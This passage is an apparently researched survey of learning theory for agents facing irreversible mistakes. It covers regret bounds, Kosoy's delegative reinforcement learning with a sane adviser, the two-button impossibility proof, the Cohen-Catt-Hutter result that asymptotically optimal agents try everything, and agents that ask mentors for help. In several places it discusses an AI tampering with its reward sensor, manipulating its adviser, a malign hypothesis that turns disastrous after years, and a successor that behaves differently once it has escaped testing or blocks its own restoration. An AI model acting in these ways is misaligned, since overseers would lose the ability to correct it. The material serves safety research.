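This hope can be stated precisely, but it appears to be still unproven in 2026. Even if proved, it would leave part of the practical problem unsolved. Redefining regret is reasonable if the aim is to define intelligent behaviour, since nobody blames a locksmith for failing to guess a random code. But the people who depend on the agent lose the 976,000 units under either definition of regret.

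### The cost of computing

So far the bounds have counted steps in the environment and ignored the computation between them. Kosoy divides algorithms with guarantees into two levels of feasibility. A *weakly feasible* algorithm may take time polynomial in the number of hypotheses, or exponential in the length of the correct one. These conditions are nearly the same, since there are about $2^k$ descriptions of length $k$. A *strongly feasible* algorithm must run in polynomial time even with the full hypothesis class the agent needs.

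A computer that checks a billion hypotheses per second can go through all the 40-bit ones in about 18 minutes, but it would need 40 trillion years for the 100-bit ones. Posterior sampling with a short list of hypotheses is weakly feasible, and so is a search through all programs below a certain length and running time. Kosoy knew of strongly feasible algorithms with guarantees only in narrow settings, such as MDPs with few states.

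Finding the exact policy that maximizes expected reward under a prior is even harder. It is usually intractable, even for a handful of small MDPs, as Kosoy notes. In her theorems, she therefore aims for policies that approach optimality in the limit.

She proposes first working out how much data an agent needs, then looking for weakly feasible algorithms, and leaving strong feasibility until last. Deep learning gives her some reason for optimism. Training a neural network exactly is NP-complete in general, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case, yet people train large networks successfully. Real problems evidently have some structure that makes them easier than the worst case. Until somebody identifies that structure, a weakly feasible algorithm with a good regret bound may still be impossible for any computer to run.

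Another approach is to give the learner a simulator. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) studies this setting in a computationally bounded world where successive observations may depend strongly on one another. A parent that can simulate its surroundings would be in a similar position, if the simulator is accurate.

### Learning without trying everything

Kosoy's main hope for shortening the period of trial and error is *hierarchy*. People can often do without some of it because the world has levels that they can study separately. They understood a good deal of physics without knowing what matter is ultimately made of. In 2018 she described three kinds of hierarchy that a theory should exploit:

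- In time, some processes run much faster than others. An agent planning over years can treat the fast ones as having settled into a steady pattern.
- In space, each part of the world interacts mainly with its neighbours, so an agent can learn local rules and combine them.
- In information, the agent first learns what general kind of environment it is in, and then the details. What it learns at the general level makes the details cheaper to learn.

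An environment with ten objects, each in one of ten conditions, has 10 billion possible states. If the objects don't affect one another, the agent can instead learn ten systems of 10 states each, and it can predict combinations it has never seen. An agent needs this kind of extrapolation when it can install a successor only once.

By 2023 Kosoy had a formal language for such environments with two operations, one that places independent parts side by side and one that stacks slow processes on fast ones. Given an environment's description in this language, an agent can compute the best policy in time polynomial in the description's length. This solves the planning problem, but the agent also has to learn the description.

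Some theorems cover learning without a full list of states. Kosoy's earlier bound for agents with an adviser grows as a power of the number of hypotheses. Her *Entropic Regret I* derives a bound for deterministic MDPs without traps that depends on the entropy of the prior and on a measure of the hypothesis class's complexity. A million equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of about 20 bits. *Dimensional regret without resets* extends the idea by replacing the numbers of states and actions with such complexity measures. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove bounds for incomplete models, which leave part of the environment unspecified. Kosoy's summary, *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, describes these bounds as not quite as tight as their classical counterparts. They extend the guarantee to more realistic environments, but they don't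 exploit hierarchy.

The available theorems on hierarchy concern prediction. Kosoy called *Ambiguous Online Learning*, from 2025, her first rigorous attempt at a theory of learning from parts. The paper lets the learner name several possible answers at once, and proves that every hypothesis class falls into one of three categories according to how many mistakes the best learner makes. In a comment, she said she had become more optimistic about other approaches. According to a summary reproduced by the news aggregator Pulse Augur, she presents a later paper, *Stringological sequence prediction I*, also about prediction, as the start of the first major advance on her formal languages. Researchers outside her programme are at a similar stage. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues study when splitting a problem into parts reduces the resources needed for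 learning, for machines that carry out a computation step by step.

*Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding application by Kosoy, still describes the full theory as something that *would* explain how learners can exponentially reduce their need for data and computation. A regret bound of this kind for an acting agent would have to cover more than prediction, because a parent that installs the wrong successor changes everything it will observe afterwards, while a wrong prediction does not change the next symbol in a sequence.

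## Can there be a regret bound when mistakes are irreversible?

UCRL2's regret bound depends on the agent being able to get from any state to any other. An agent that installs a permanent successor can't assume this. If its hypothesis class contains traps that it can't recognize in advance, there may be no algorithm with a sublinear regret bound.

### Two buttons

An agent faces two buttons, A and B. One gives a reward of +1 at every later step and the other gives −1, and the agent can never switch. In environment X the good button is A, and in environment Y it is B. The two environments look identical until the agent presses a button.

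Suppose the agent presses A with probability $p$ and then collects $T$ rewards. The best policy earns $T$ in either environment. In X the agent expects $pT-(1-p)T$, and in Y the opposite, so

$$\mathrm{Reg}(X)=2(1-p)T,\qquad \mathrm{Reg}(Y)=2pT.$$

These add up to $2T$ whatever $p$ is, so at least one of them is $T$ or more. The agent can choose $p$ after any amount of computation and with full knowledge of the horizon, but it must use the same $p$ in both environments because it has observed nothing that distinguishes them.

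Waiting doesn't help. Suppose each step of waiting earns 0, and the agent waits $n$ steps out of $T$ before pressing A. In X it loses $n$. In Y it loses $n$ by waiting and $2(T-n)$ by pressing the wrong button, for a total of $2T-n$. The losses in X and Y again add up to $2T$.

| Policy | Regret in X | Regret in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Press A at once | 0 | $2T$ |
| Press B at once | $2T$ | 0 |
| Toss a coin | $T$ | $T$ |
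| Never press | $T$ | $T$ |

The class containing X and Y is therefore unlearnable. So is every larger class that includes them, since an algorithm for the larger class would have to succeed in both. A program of a few lines can simulate either environment, so the class of all computable environments is unlearnable too. Even AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, has no regret bound over that class. AIXI maximizes expected reward under a prior that covers every computable environment and favours those with short descriptions.

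Kosoy makes the same argument by pairing her small MDP with a second environment in which the right and wrong actions are swapped. No algorithm can learn both, so she concludes that an agent can't overcome the problem without prior knowledge of its environment.

A prior reduces the average loss but doesn't make it sublinear. An agent that gives X a probability of 0.99 should press A, and its Bayesian regret is then $0.01\times 2T=0.02T$, or 0.02 per step however long the horizon. A parent that must choose between two permanent successors, one of them corrupt, is in the same position if it can't tell them apart beforehand.

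### Chance or ignorance?

Suppose instead that there is only one environment, and a fair coin inside it decides which button is good. Every policy then has an expected reward of 0, so every policy is optimal and has no regret, and neither button is a trap. Yet the agent faces the same odds as when X and Y were separate hypotheses with equal probabilities. Kosoy pointed this out in 2018. Whether an action is a trap depends on how we divide uncertainty between the agent's ignorance and chance in the world, and so did the measured regret in the password game.

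If the coin is biased so that A is good with probability 0.9, pressing A earns an expected 0.8 per step and pressing B an expected −0.8. Only pressing B is then a trap, even though pressing A leads to a permanently bad outcome one time in ten.

In the extreme case, designers could merge all their hypotheses into a single environment that begins by drawing one of them at random, according to the prior. The hypothesis class then has one member, and the policy that maximizes expected reward has zero regret in it. But a parent with two look-alike successors would have zero regret in this sense and still install the corrupt one half the time. A regret bound is informative about traps only if the hypotheses are kept separate where the difference between them matters, and the two-button proof applies to exactly those cases.

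### Settling for less than low regret

Regret compares the agent with one that acted well from the beginning. A more lenient standard compares it only with the best it can still do from where it is. Let $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ be the expected discounted future reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ be the highest value that any policy could have from that point. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment,

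$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over time tends to zero. An agent that has pressed the wrong button passes both tests, because every policy now does equally badly. This makes asymptotic optimality achievable where sublinear regret isn't, and researchers have found several agents that achieve it in all computable environments.

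Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that strong asymptotic optimality is dangerous. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value eventually stays at least some fixed amount below the maximum. Individual rewards can still reach the maximum infinitely often, as long as maximal rewards don't fill most of the period the agent cares about. Under this assumption, for any event $E$, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause $E$ or reach a point after which $E$ is inaccessible.

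An event $E$ is accessible infinitely often if some recognizable situation keeps recurring and some computable plan of fixed length would bring about $E$ from there with at least a fixed probability $\varepsilon>0$. Otherwise $E$ becomes inaccessible. In the case that matters here, $E$ is the agent's own destruction. A capable agent in the real world can nearly always find some way to destroy itself, so Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it has permanently lost every such way, and the theorem takes its name from this term.

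The proof shows that the agent has to try everything:

1. Suppose the agent carries out some plan in a recurring situation only finitely many times, say nine.
2. Consider an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the tenth attempt and then pays the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, and nothing the agent has ever observed rules it out.
3. In that environment, the best available value is 1 whenever the agent is about to complete the plan for the tenth time. The agent never does so, and its own value stays below 1 by a margin, because there is no heaven in the world it actually experiences.
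4. The difference therefore doesn't tend to zero in that environment, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. So the agent must carry out the plan infinitely often.

For plans of several steps, the proof also needs an induction on their length, to show that the agent keeps reaching the last step. The theorem then follows, because if each separate attempt causes $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the chance of avoiding $E$ through $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, this bound is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

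A weakly asymptotically optimal agent can also avoid $E$ if opportunities to cause it become so rare that their share of all time steps does not stay above any positive level.

Besides destruction, $E$ can be the event that the agent permanently gives control to a successor with the wrong goals, if we treat self-modification as a move into a new state of the environment, as Kosoy does. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually either give up control in this way or lose the ability to do so.

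However, the theorem gives no time by which disaster becomes likely. The proof requires infinitely many attempts, but they can be very far apart. If the agent tried a plan with a 1% risk only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the chance of disaster wouldn't reach one half until the 69th attempt, at step $10^{69}$. The theorem also depends on the agent treating every computable environment as possible, including one where an action that failed nine times leads to paradise on the tenth attempt. The proof doesn't apply if designers exclude such environments.

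The assumption about heaven matters less than it seems to, because Cohen and colleagues point out that all the known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even if there is a heaven. One of these agents uses Thompson sampling, another name for the posterior sampling on which Kosoy's algorithm is based. The usual way to avoid the problem is to assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which Cohen and colleagues think may have misled the field. An algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another kind, but an algorithm designed for a world where every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically, because it ignores catastrophes.

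### An agent that stops exploring

One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. He thought it very unlikely that he could fly and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful and could never find out.

An agent that simply maximizes expected reward under its prior doesn't have to. In an example from the same paper, action 0 always pays 0.5. Action 1 pays nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent gives a probability of one half to the date never coming. Its discount factor is 0.9. At the first step there is a 25% chance that action 1 already pays, so trying it once and then choosing accordingly is worth

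$$0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.9\times 0.5\approx 0.59,$$

which is better than the 0.5 from playing safe. Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the date never comes rises to 102/103, or about 99%. One more try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent never tries again. If the date was actually step 150, the agent loses 0.5 per step forever.

That is linear regret, but the decision looks sensible. Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable for an agent like AIXI to decide at some point that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Such an agent gives up any assurance of doing well in the particular world it is in. In a 2018 exchange, Kosoy and Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, disagreed mainly about whether to accept this.

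### Taylor and Kosoy

Kosoy asked how humanity has avoided traps so far. Children explore freely while their parents keep them from fatal mistakes. The parents learned from earlier generations, and evolution put some knowledge into everyone's genes, but this chain has to start somewhere. She suggested that the world may be forgiving, because a single person or small group can't easily lead the whole species into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely agree to try something strange at the same time. Human history would then be roughly like episodic learning, with each life as an episode. She noted that this would be a bad sign for surviving the risks of AI, though she later called the remark very speculative.

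Taylor answered that people avoid large-scale traps by thinking. Nobody is born with the knowledge needed to deal with chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and nobody could discover all of it alone in a lifetime. People also can't test theories of deterrence by starting nuclear wars. She didn't find the survival of life on Earth reassuring, since most species have gone extinct.

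The disagreement was partly about words, since Kosoy's "learning" can include any amount of thinking. She wanted to describe the kinds of environment in which an agent can acquire the knowledge to deal with a trap before reaching it. She also thought the ozone layer was weak evidence for Taylor's view, because governments acted only after some of the damage was visible. An agent that installs a permanent successor gets no such warning.

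Taylor then gave a case in which posterior sampling, a standard learning algorithm, would probably start a nuclear war. Suppose an agent believes there is a 5% chance that nuclear war would be good in the long run, perhaps because it would destroy other dangerous technologies. The agent acts on this hypothesis 5% of the time. If no new evidence arrives, the chance that it has started a war after 20 rounds of sampling is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Kosoy replied that a suitable agent would first discard the hypothesis in favour of war, or give it much less weight, because its initial, peaceful policy would lose value much faster if that hypothesis were true. This produces the right behaviour here, but the fact that a policy does badly under a hypothesis isn't evidence that the hypothesis is false.

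Kosoy raised the two-button problem herself and asked which assumption could exclude X or Y. Taylor would exclude neither. She would instead give up on optimality across a whole class of environments, choose a good fixed prior, and let the agent do what seems best under it. She accepted that learning theory might help people choose the prior, but didn't expect it to produce an algorithm fit to make big decisions about the world.

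Kosoy had several reasons for not giving up. One practical reason was that agents seem able to approximate the best policy under a prior efficiently only when the hypotheses form a class they can learn, though she had no proof of this. Another was that Taylor's approach gives a guarantee only on average, which makes the success of intelligence look like a coincidence. Intelligent animals do better than animals that rely on instinct, and human intelligence works in many surroundings even though it evolved in a narrow range of them.

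She also argued that a pure Bayesian agent can suffer from "Bayesian paranoia". Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step and thinks that lifting its left arm has a 99% chance of raising this to 0.51 and a 1% chance of lowering it to −1 forever. The expected gain is 0.0099 per step and the expected loss is 0.015, so it never lifts its arm and never learns that the fear was groundless. Kosoy thinks that some optimism is part of what we mean by rationality, and that it has worked well in the past. Early experimenters with electricity and chemistry went ahead even though they didn't know enough physics to be sure that they wouldn't destroy the world. People began to worry about particular experiments only when they knew enough to identify a specific danger, as Edward Teller did when he suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

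That record is weaker evidence than it appears, because if an experiment had destroyed the world, nobody would be here to record it. Taylor answered the charge of coincidence by saying that evolution tries many simple priors and keeps the ones that work. She did concede to Kosoy that Bayesian theory doesn't explain why there are any simple priors that work well in our universe for an agent with limited computing power, and that this needs an explanation.

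The two positions are closer than they sound, because excluding Y from the hypothesis class has the same effect on the agent as giving Y a prior probability of zero. A designer who thinks Y has a 1% chance can keep it and accept an average loss of 0.02 per step, or exclude it and prove a regret bound of zero. The zero bound is stronger only because the designer has assumed that Y is impossible. For an irreversible decision about a successor, that 1% chance is the risk people care about, so Taylor describes the situation more candidly. Kosoy's programme would have the advantage if somebody found a reason, other than wanting a theorem, to think that our world belongs to a learnable class.

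### What could make the world favourable?

Kosoy considered several assumptions that might provide this reason. The most straightforward is that there is a *safe baseline policy*, a known way of behaving that rarely leads into a trap. The agent may then depart from the baseline only to a limited extent, which Kosoy would measure by Rényi divergence. In its simplest form, the limit is that no course of events may be more than $k$ times as likely under the agent as under the baseline. If the baseline falls into a trap with probability $q$, the agent does so with probability at most $kq$. With $q$ at one in a million and $k=1{,}000$, the risk is at most 0.1%.

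The same restriction makes it hard to do anything new. If the baseline would install a particular highly capable successor with probability one in a billion, the agent can install it with probability at most one in a million. The assumption is useful for self-modifications that the baseline already makes fairly often, such as routine software updates, but much less useful for ones that would make the agent far more capable. Kosoy also observed that the assumption excludes very little by itself, because for any learnable class, the learning algorithm can serve as its own baseline. The assumption becomes informative only with a further condition, such as a limit on the baseline's computation.

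A more ambitious idea is that reality has layers, each of which an agent can explore safely once it knows the previous ones. Kosoy imagined a series of learners $A_0, A_1, A_2,\dots$, such as evolution, then humanity, then a single person or small group, and perhaps then an artificial general intelligence. Each inherits what the one before it learned and is better at pursuing goals. Kosoy assumed that $A_0$ rarely falls into traps, that $A_1$ rarely falls into them after learning from what $A_0$ observed, and so on. Taylor doubted that people could finish exploring even the present layer, since that would include nuclear war.

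A line of successors looks like such a series, but the assumption then requires each version's experience to be enough to make the next version safe, which is most of what we wanted to establish. That is plausible for small changes. After a large increase in ability, though, the successor has options its parent never had, so the parent's records contain no examples of what happens when an agent uses them. Kosoy admitted that an assumption like this concerns the prior as a whole, and that it might amount to no more than assuming the prior is learnable.

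She also sketched an *optimistic prior*, which gives more weight to environments in which the agent's own policy would have low regret. Because the policy and the prior depend on each other, she defined them together as an equilibrium of a cooperative game. Taylor called this a hack, comparing it to assuming that things magically end up lower than expected when one needs a theory of gravity. Another weakness is that the definition can allow more than one equilibrium, and nothing in it favours the one that matches the real world. In the two-button example, if the optimism is strong, an agent that is nearly sure of X and presses A is in equilibrium, and so is one that is nearly sure of Y and presses B.

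Taylor proposed starting from features of our universe that help people avoid traps: causes act mainly on their surroundings, disturbances tend to die out, and there are many agents. Kosoy thought these features made the world *effectively reversible* for humanity as a whole, as long as nobody applies too much optimization power, which roughly means steering the world too far from its usual course. The second law of thermodynamics rules out exact reversibility, but people can repair most kinds of damage if they have a lasting source of usable energy such as the sun. Kosoy would also allow irreversible changes that stay local, if there is plenty of room elsewhere.

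Self-modification fits this assumption badly. Computers are designed so that small changes persist, and altering one bit of a program can reverse what it does. An agent could make a modification reversible by leaving a copy of its old program with someone who can restore it. But an agent usually builds a successor to get more optimization power, and the assumption excludes agents that apply too much of it. A successor much more capable than its parent may be able to prevent the restoration.

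Taylor's suggestion suits computers better. When small changes to a system have large and predictable effects, somebody has usually designed it to work that way, so at least some agents can understand it. An agent might then foresee what a modification would do without trying it. Kosoy thought this could go beyond effective reversibility, but she didn't know how to formalize it or whether it was justified. Her own idea for predicting the effects of untried actions was to assume that the world follows analytic functions, which are smooth functions whose behaviour in one region determines their behaviour everywhere. A program, such as a successor with a hidden password, can contain an "if" clause that takes effect only in circumstances nobody has observed, so programs fit this assumption poorly, as Kosoy recognized.

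None of these assumptions clearly holds for the modifications that matter most, so the agent needs another source of knowledge about which modifications are traps. Kosoy argues that prior knowledge is a modest requirement, since people already have it for any task a person can accomplish, and an adviser can pass it on to the agent. Judging a software update may be such a task, but nobody has yet built, or safely approved, a successor more intelligent than any human.

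## Can an adviser keep the learner out of traps?

An agent facing the two buttons can't learn on its own which one is safe without pressing one. If an adviser already knows, the agent can let the adviser press first and watch. *Delegative reinforcement learning* adds this option to the learning problem. Kosoy knew of no earlier regret bound for an agent that avoids traps by asking for help.

### Handing over a decision

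In each round, the agent either acts itself or delegates to the adviser. When it delegates, the adviser picks an action, which affects the environment as if the agent had taken it. The agent then sees the action and the resulting state. The reward depends only on the state, and the agent knows the reward function.

The adviser doesn't have to be very good. Kosoy's theorem requires an *ε-sane* adviser, who meets two conditions in every state:

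- The adviser never takes an action that is a trap.
- With probability greater than $\varepsilon$, the adviser takes an action that is optimal in the long run.

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the adviser may choose a mediocre action almost nine times in ten, so an agent that always delegated could have high regret. At a row of slot machines, where nothing is a trap, even an adviser who picks machines at random is sane, so the agent has to find the best machine itself.

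The agent starts with $N$ hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. The adviser is sane under all of them, so it never takes an action $b$ under a hypothesis where $b$ is a trap. As soon as the agent sees the adviser take $b$, it can rule out every hypothesis under which $b$ is a trap.

In Kosoy's small MDP, action $b$ is the trap, and in its mirror image the trap is action $a$. An agent that doesn't know which MDP it is in delegates once to a sane adviser and learns which it is from the adviser's choice. It has no regret, because the adviser's action was the right one.

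### The algorithm

Kosoy's algorithm is a form of posterior sampling with a safety check. The designers choose an interval length $\ell$ and a probability threshold $\eta$, and the agent proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of $\ell$ steps, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and adopts an optimal policy for that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis still under consideration. If the adviser might take the action under all of them, the agent takes it. If the adviser would never take it under at least one of them, the agent delegates.
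3. After each step, it updates its probabilities on the new state and on the adviser's action, if there was one.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below $\eta$.
5. If it discards the hypothesis it was following, it takes any action that passes the check until the interval ends, and delegates when there is none.

The fourth step lets the agent take calculated risks. Without it, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a trillion could keep the agent delegating for as long as that hypothesis remained possible.

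Kosoy thinks the check also helps against a malign hypothesis that predicts everything correctly for years and then makes a disastrous action look best. At that moment the hypotheses predict different behaviour from the adviser, so the agent delegates to the adviser, whose behaviour refutes the malign hypothesis. This fails if the malign hypothesis has become so probable that the agent has already discarded the true one.

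### The bound

Let $\mathrm{Reg}_k(\gamma)$ be the agent's regret when hypothesis $k$ is true, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Kosoy proves that, when the discount factor $\gamma$ is close enough to 1,

$$\frac1N\sum_{k}\mathrm{Reg}_k(\gamma)\le C\left(\eta N+\frac{\bar t}{\ell}+\sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\ell\ln N}{\eta}}+\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\ell\ln N}{\eta^2}\Big(\frac1\varepsilon+A\Big)\right).$$

Here $A$ is the number of actions, and $\bar t$ measures how many steps' worth of reward the learner can lose through a mistake that isn't a trap, averaged over the hypotheses. The constant $C$ doesn't depend on any of the other quantities, and the theorem doesn't give its value.

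This is a Bayesian bound for $N$ equally likely hypotheses, so the worst-case bound is $N$ times larger. With the best choice of $\eta$ and $\ell$, the regret under every hypothesis is at most

$$C\left(N^6\,\ln N\,\Big(\frac1\varepsilon+A\Big)(\bar t+1)(1-\gamma)\right)^{1/4}.$$

The bound tends to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the class is learnable even though it contains traps. In unscaled units, regret grows as the horizon to the power 3/4. The number of delegations grows as the fourth root of the horizon, so making the horizon 10,000 times as long increases the number of delegations about tenfold.

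Suppose there are 10 hypotheses and 5 actions, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\bar t=9$. If $C$ were 1, the worst-case bound would become informative at a horizon of about 345 million steps and would guarantee a loss of at most 10% at about 3.5 trillion steps. The Bayesian bound would become informative at about 34,500 steps. These horizons are long for such a small problem, but without an adviser there would be no sublinear bound at all.

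### Why it holds

The agent can enter a trap only after it has wrongly discarded the true hypothesis. Until then, it acts only when the adviser might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis, including the true one, and a sane adviser never enters a trap. Each time the agent discards anything, the chance that the true hypothesis's probability has fallen below $\eta$ is at most $\eta$, and it can discard at most $N-1$ times. This gives the first term of the bound, $\eta N$.

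The second term comes from dividing the run into intervals. A mistake that isn't a trap can leave the agent in a worse state at the end of an interval, and the agent then loses at most about $\bar t$ steps' worth of reward. There are roughly $1/((1-\gamma)\ell)$ intervals before discounting makes the rest unimportant. The total loss, after scaling, is $\bar t/\ell$.

The third term covers intervals in which the agent follows a policy based on a wrong hypothesis. If that policy earns less than the right one would, the rewards carry information about which hypothesis is true. With $N$ equally likely hypotheses, the agent is missing only $\ln N$ nats of information, so it can't keep losing reward this way for long.

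A similar argument limits the number of delegations. The agent delegates because the hypotheses disagree about its preferred action. Under the hypothesis it is following, the adviser would take that action with probability above $\varepsilon$, but under some other hypothesis the adviser would never take it. Both hypotheses have probability at least $\eta$, so watching the adviser provides at least about $\eta\varepsilon$ of information on average. The agent has $\ln N$ to learn in total, so it delegates at most about $\ln N/(\eta\varepsilon)$ times when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/A$. The last term of the bound accounts for the reward the agent loses when the adviser acts suboptimally.

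Designers can make the agent safer by using more of the adviser's time. In the example with 10 hypotheses, $\eta=0.001$ keeps the average chance of discarding the true hypothesis, and so of entering a trap, below 0.9%, with a limit on the order of 35,000 delegations. Lowering $\eta$ to one in a million brings that chance below one in 100,000, but raises the limit to about 35 million delegations. It also makes the last term of the regret bound a million times larger, so the agent needs a much longer horizon to achieve the same regret.

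### What the theorem assumes

There are finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the hypotheses include the true environment and the true adviser. The designers must know $\varepsilon$ or a lower bound on it, and must fix the horizon in advance because $\eta$ and $\ell$ depend on the horizon.

Delegation must have no side effects. Kosoy acknowledges that this is never quite true of people, since the adviser will at least remember having acted. The adviser also has to be ready to take over at any step, which no human could do for an agent that acts thousands of times per second. Treating an interval of steps as one action would give the adviser more time, but the number of possible actions would grow exponentially with the interval's length. With 5 actions per step, a ten-step interval has nearly 10 million.

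The condition on the adviser is stronger than it looks, because it applies in every state, including states that only the agent would reach. Kosoy's first version of the idea, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, requires even more, because the adviser's most likely action must always be the optimal one. In that version the agent doesn't know the reward either, so it has to learn both the reward and the traps from the adviser.

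### When the reward or the adviser goes wrong

An agent may also reach a state in which it can no longer trust its reward signal or its adviser, for instance by tampering with the sensor that measures its reward or by manipulating the adviser into approving everything. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) calls such states *corrupt* and treats them as traps.

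In each hypothesis, the designers replace all the corrupt states with a single state that the agent can't leave and that gives zero reward, then run the same algorithm. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per step, while a tampered sensor would report 1. In the modified hypotheses, tampering yields nothing, so the agent has no reason to try it. The agent may not know which actions count as tampering, but where the hypotheses differ, it delegates to the adviser.

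The adviser now has to be sane only in uncorrupted states, but must never take an action there that leads to a corrupt state. The hypotheses must agree about the reward in uncorrupted states, and there must be a nearly optimal way to act that never leaves those states. Under these assumptions, the regret again shrinks as $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$.

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2019), the method ensures that nobody ever tampers with the agent's reward or advice, and it protects the agent from harmful self-modifications. "Ever" is too strong, since the agent may still discard the true hypothesis. The protection also depends on an adviser who never causes corruption, which Kosoy calls unrealistic for humans. She adds that if the adviser can already avoid every catastrophe, the agent is a poor model of an AI that we need to prevent them. MIRI mentions a later variant in which the agent can handle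 catastrophes that the adviser couldn't handle alone.

### Other agents that ask for help

In 2020 Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a *pessimistic* agent, which plans for the worst case among the world models it finds plausible and can hand decisions to a mentor. Over time, it comes to perform at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it asks for help tends to zero. Given an assumption about its models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will also, with high probability, never cause certain kinds of unprecedented event. Installing a radically new successor would be unprecedented, so an agent like this would probably leave the first such step to its mentor.

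Both this agent and Kosoy's maintain probabilities over complete models of the world. Plaut, Zhu and Russell do without these probabilities in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). They object that a finite list of possible environments is unrealistic, and that a longer list usually makes the probabilities too hard to compute.

In their model, the agent sees a situation in each round and either acts or asks what the mentor would do. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the chance of getting through round $t$ without a catastrophe, given that there has been none so far. The chance of surviving all $T$ rounds is the product of the payoffs. Regret compares this product with the mentor's:

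$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(\text{mentor's action})-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(\text{agent's action}).$$

The agent never observes the payoffs, because one can see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. To apply an answer to a new situation, it relies on *local generalization*, the assumption that if two situations are a distance $d$ apart, using the mentor's action from one in the other reduces safety by at most $Ld$, for some constant $L$.

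Sublinear regret isn't enough here. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe, and the agent has a $1/\sqrt T$ chance of catastrophe in each of $T$ rounds. The average risk per round tends to zero as $T$ grows, but with 10,000 rounds the risk is 1% per round, and the chance of surviving all of them is $0.99^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{-44}$. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, not the average, to tend to zero as the horizon grows. Kosoy's condition looks weaker but has a similar effect, since low regret over an unbroken run limits the chance of a trap.

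Their first theorem shows that, in general, an agent that asks in only a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor can avoid one with certainty. As a rough illustration, suppose there are a million rounds, the agent asks 1,000 times, and the mentor's correct answer varies unpredictably among 10,000 small regions of the space of situations. The agent learns the answer in at most a tenth of the regions and guesses in the rest. If half its guesses are wrong and each wrong guess carries a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, which local generalization permits for a suitable $L$, the risks add up to about 45, and the agent's chance of survival is around $e^{-45}$.

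The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a sufficiently simple class. The positive theorem covers two cases. In the first, the class has finite *Littlestone dimension*, a measure of how many mistakes an adversary can force on a learner that sees the correct answer after each round. In the second, the class has finite *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of situations that the class can label in every possible way, and the situations arrive with some randomness, so an adversary doesn't fully control them. In both cases, the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor for help tend to zero. Roughly, an agent that could learn to imitate the mentor when mistakes are harmless can also learn to do so when they are fatal.

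This mentor doesn't have to be sane in Kosoy's sense. But if the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent can have about the same chance and still satisfy the guarantee. Regret also compares the agent with the mentor in the situations the agent encounters, so the agent incurs no regret for reaching a situation where even the mentor would probably fail.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same model in one step of its analysis. It also considers the sum of the excess risks instead of the product of the survival chances, and interprets this sum as the total irreversible damage. Again the total has to tend to zero as the horizon grows. If the mentor is optimal, the total can never fall within a single run, so an agent with a longer horizon has to be more careful from the start.

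### Expanding what is known to be safe

Kosoy's *expanding safety envelope* needs no adviser during the run. Each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that are safe under it, and the list includes at least one optimal action in every state. The agent first explores with the actions that are on every list and eliminates hypotheses that don't fit what it sees. Other actions may then be on all the remaining lists, so it can explore further.

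An agent faces three doors and knows only that the first is safe. Behind the first door is a sign that shows which of the other two hides a trap, so the agent can read it and then use the other safe door. If the sign were behind the second door, the agent couldn't reach it without risking the trap.

Under this restriction, checking whether the procedure will succeed takes time polynomial in the numbers of states and hypotheses, while even checking whether an agent can learn a given prior is NP-hard in general. Kosoy left open what regret bounds one could prove for the procedure. She expects that an agent with a rich set of hypotheses could identify new safe actions only approximately.

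For self-modification, the first step could be to test a successor in a sealed simulation. If tests already known to be safe reveal how the successor will behave once it has control, the agent can add switching to that successor to its set of safe actions. It can't add a successor that behaves differently when it knows it has escaped the test, unless something else the agent may safely do reveals the difference.

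| Approach | Main assumptions | How often the agent asks | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's delegative agent | The true environment and adviser are among finitely many hypotheses; the adviser avoids all traps and sometimes acts optimally | About as often as the fourth root of the horizon | Average regret tends to zero compared with the best policy |
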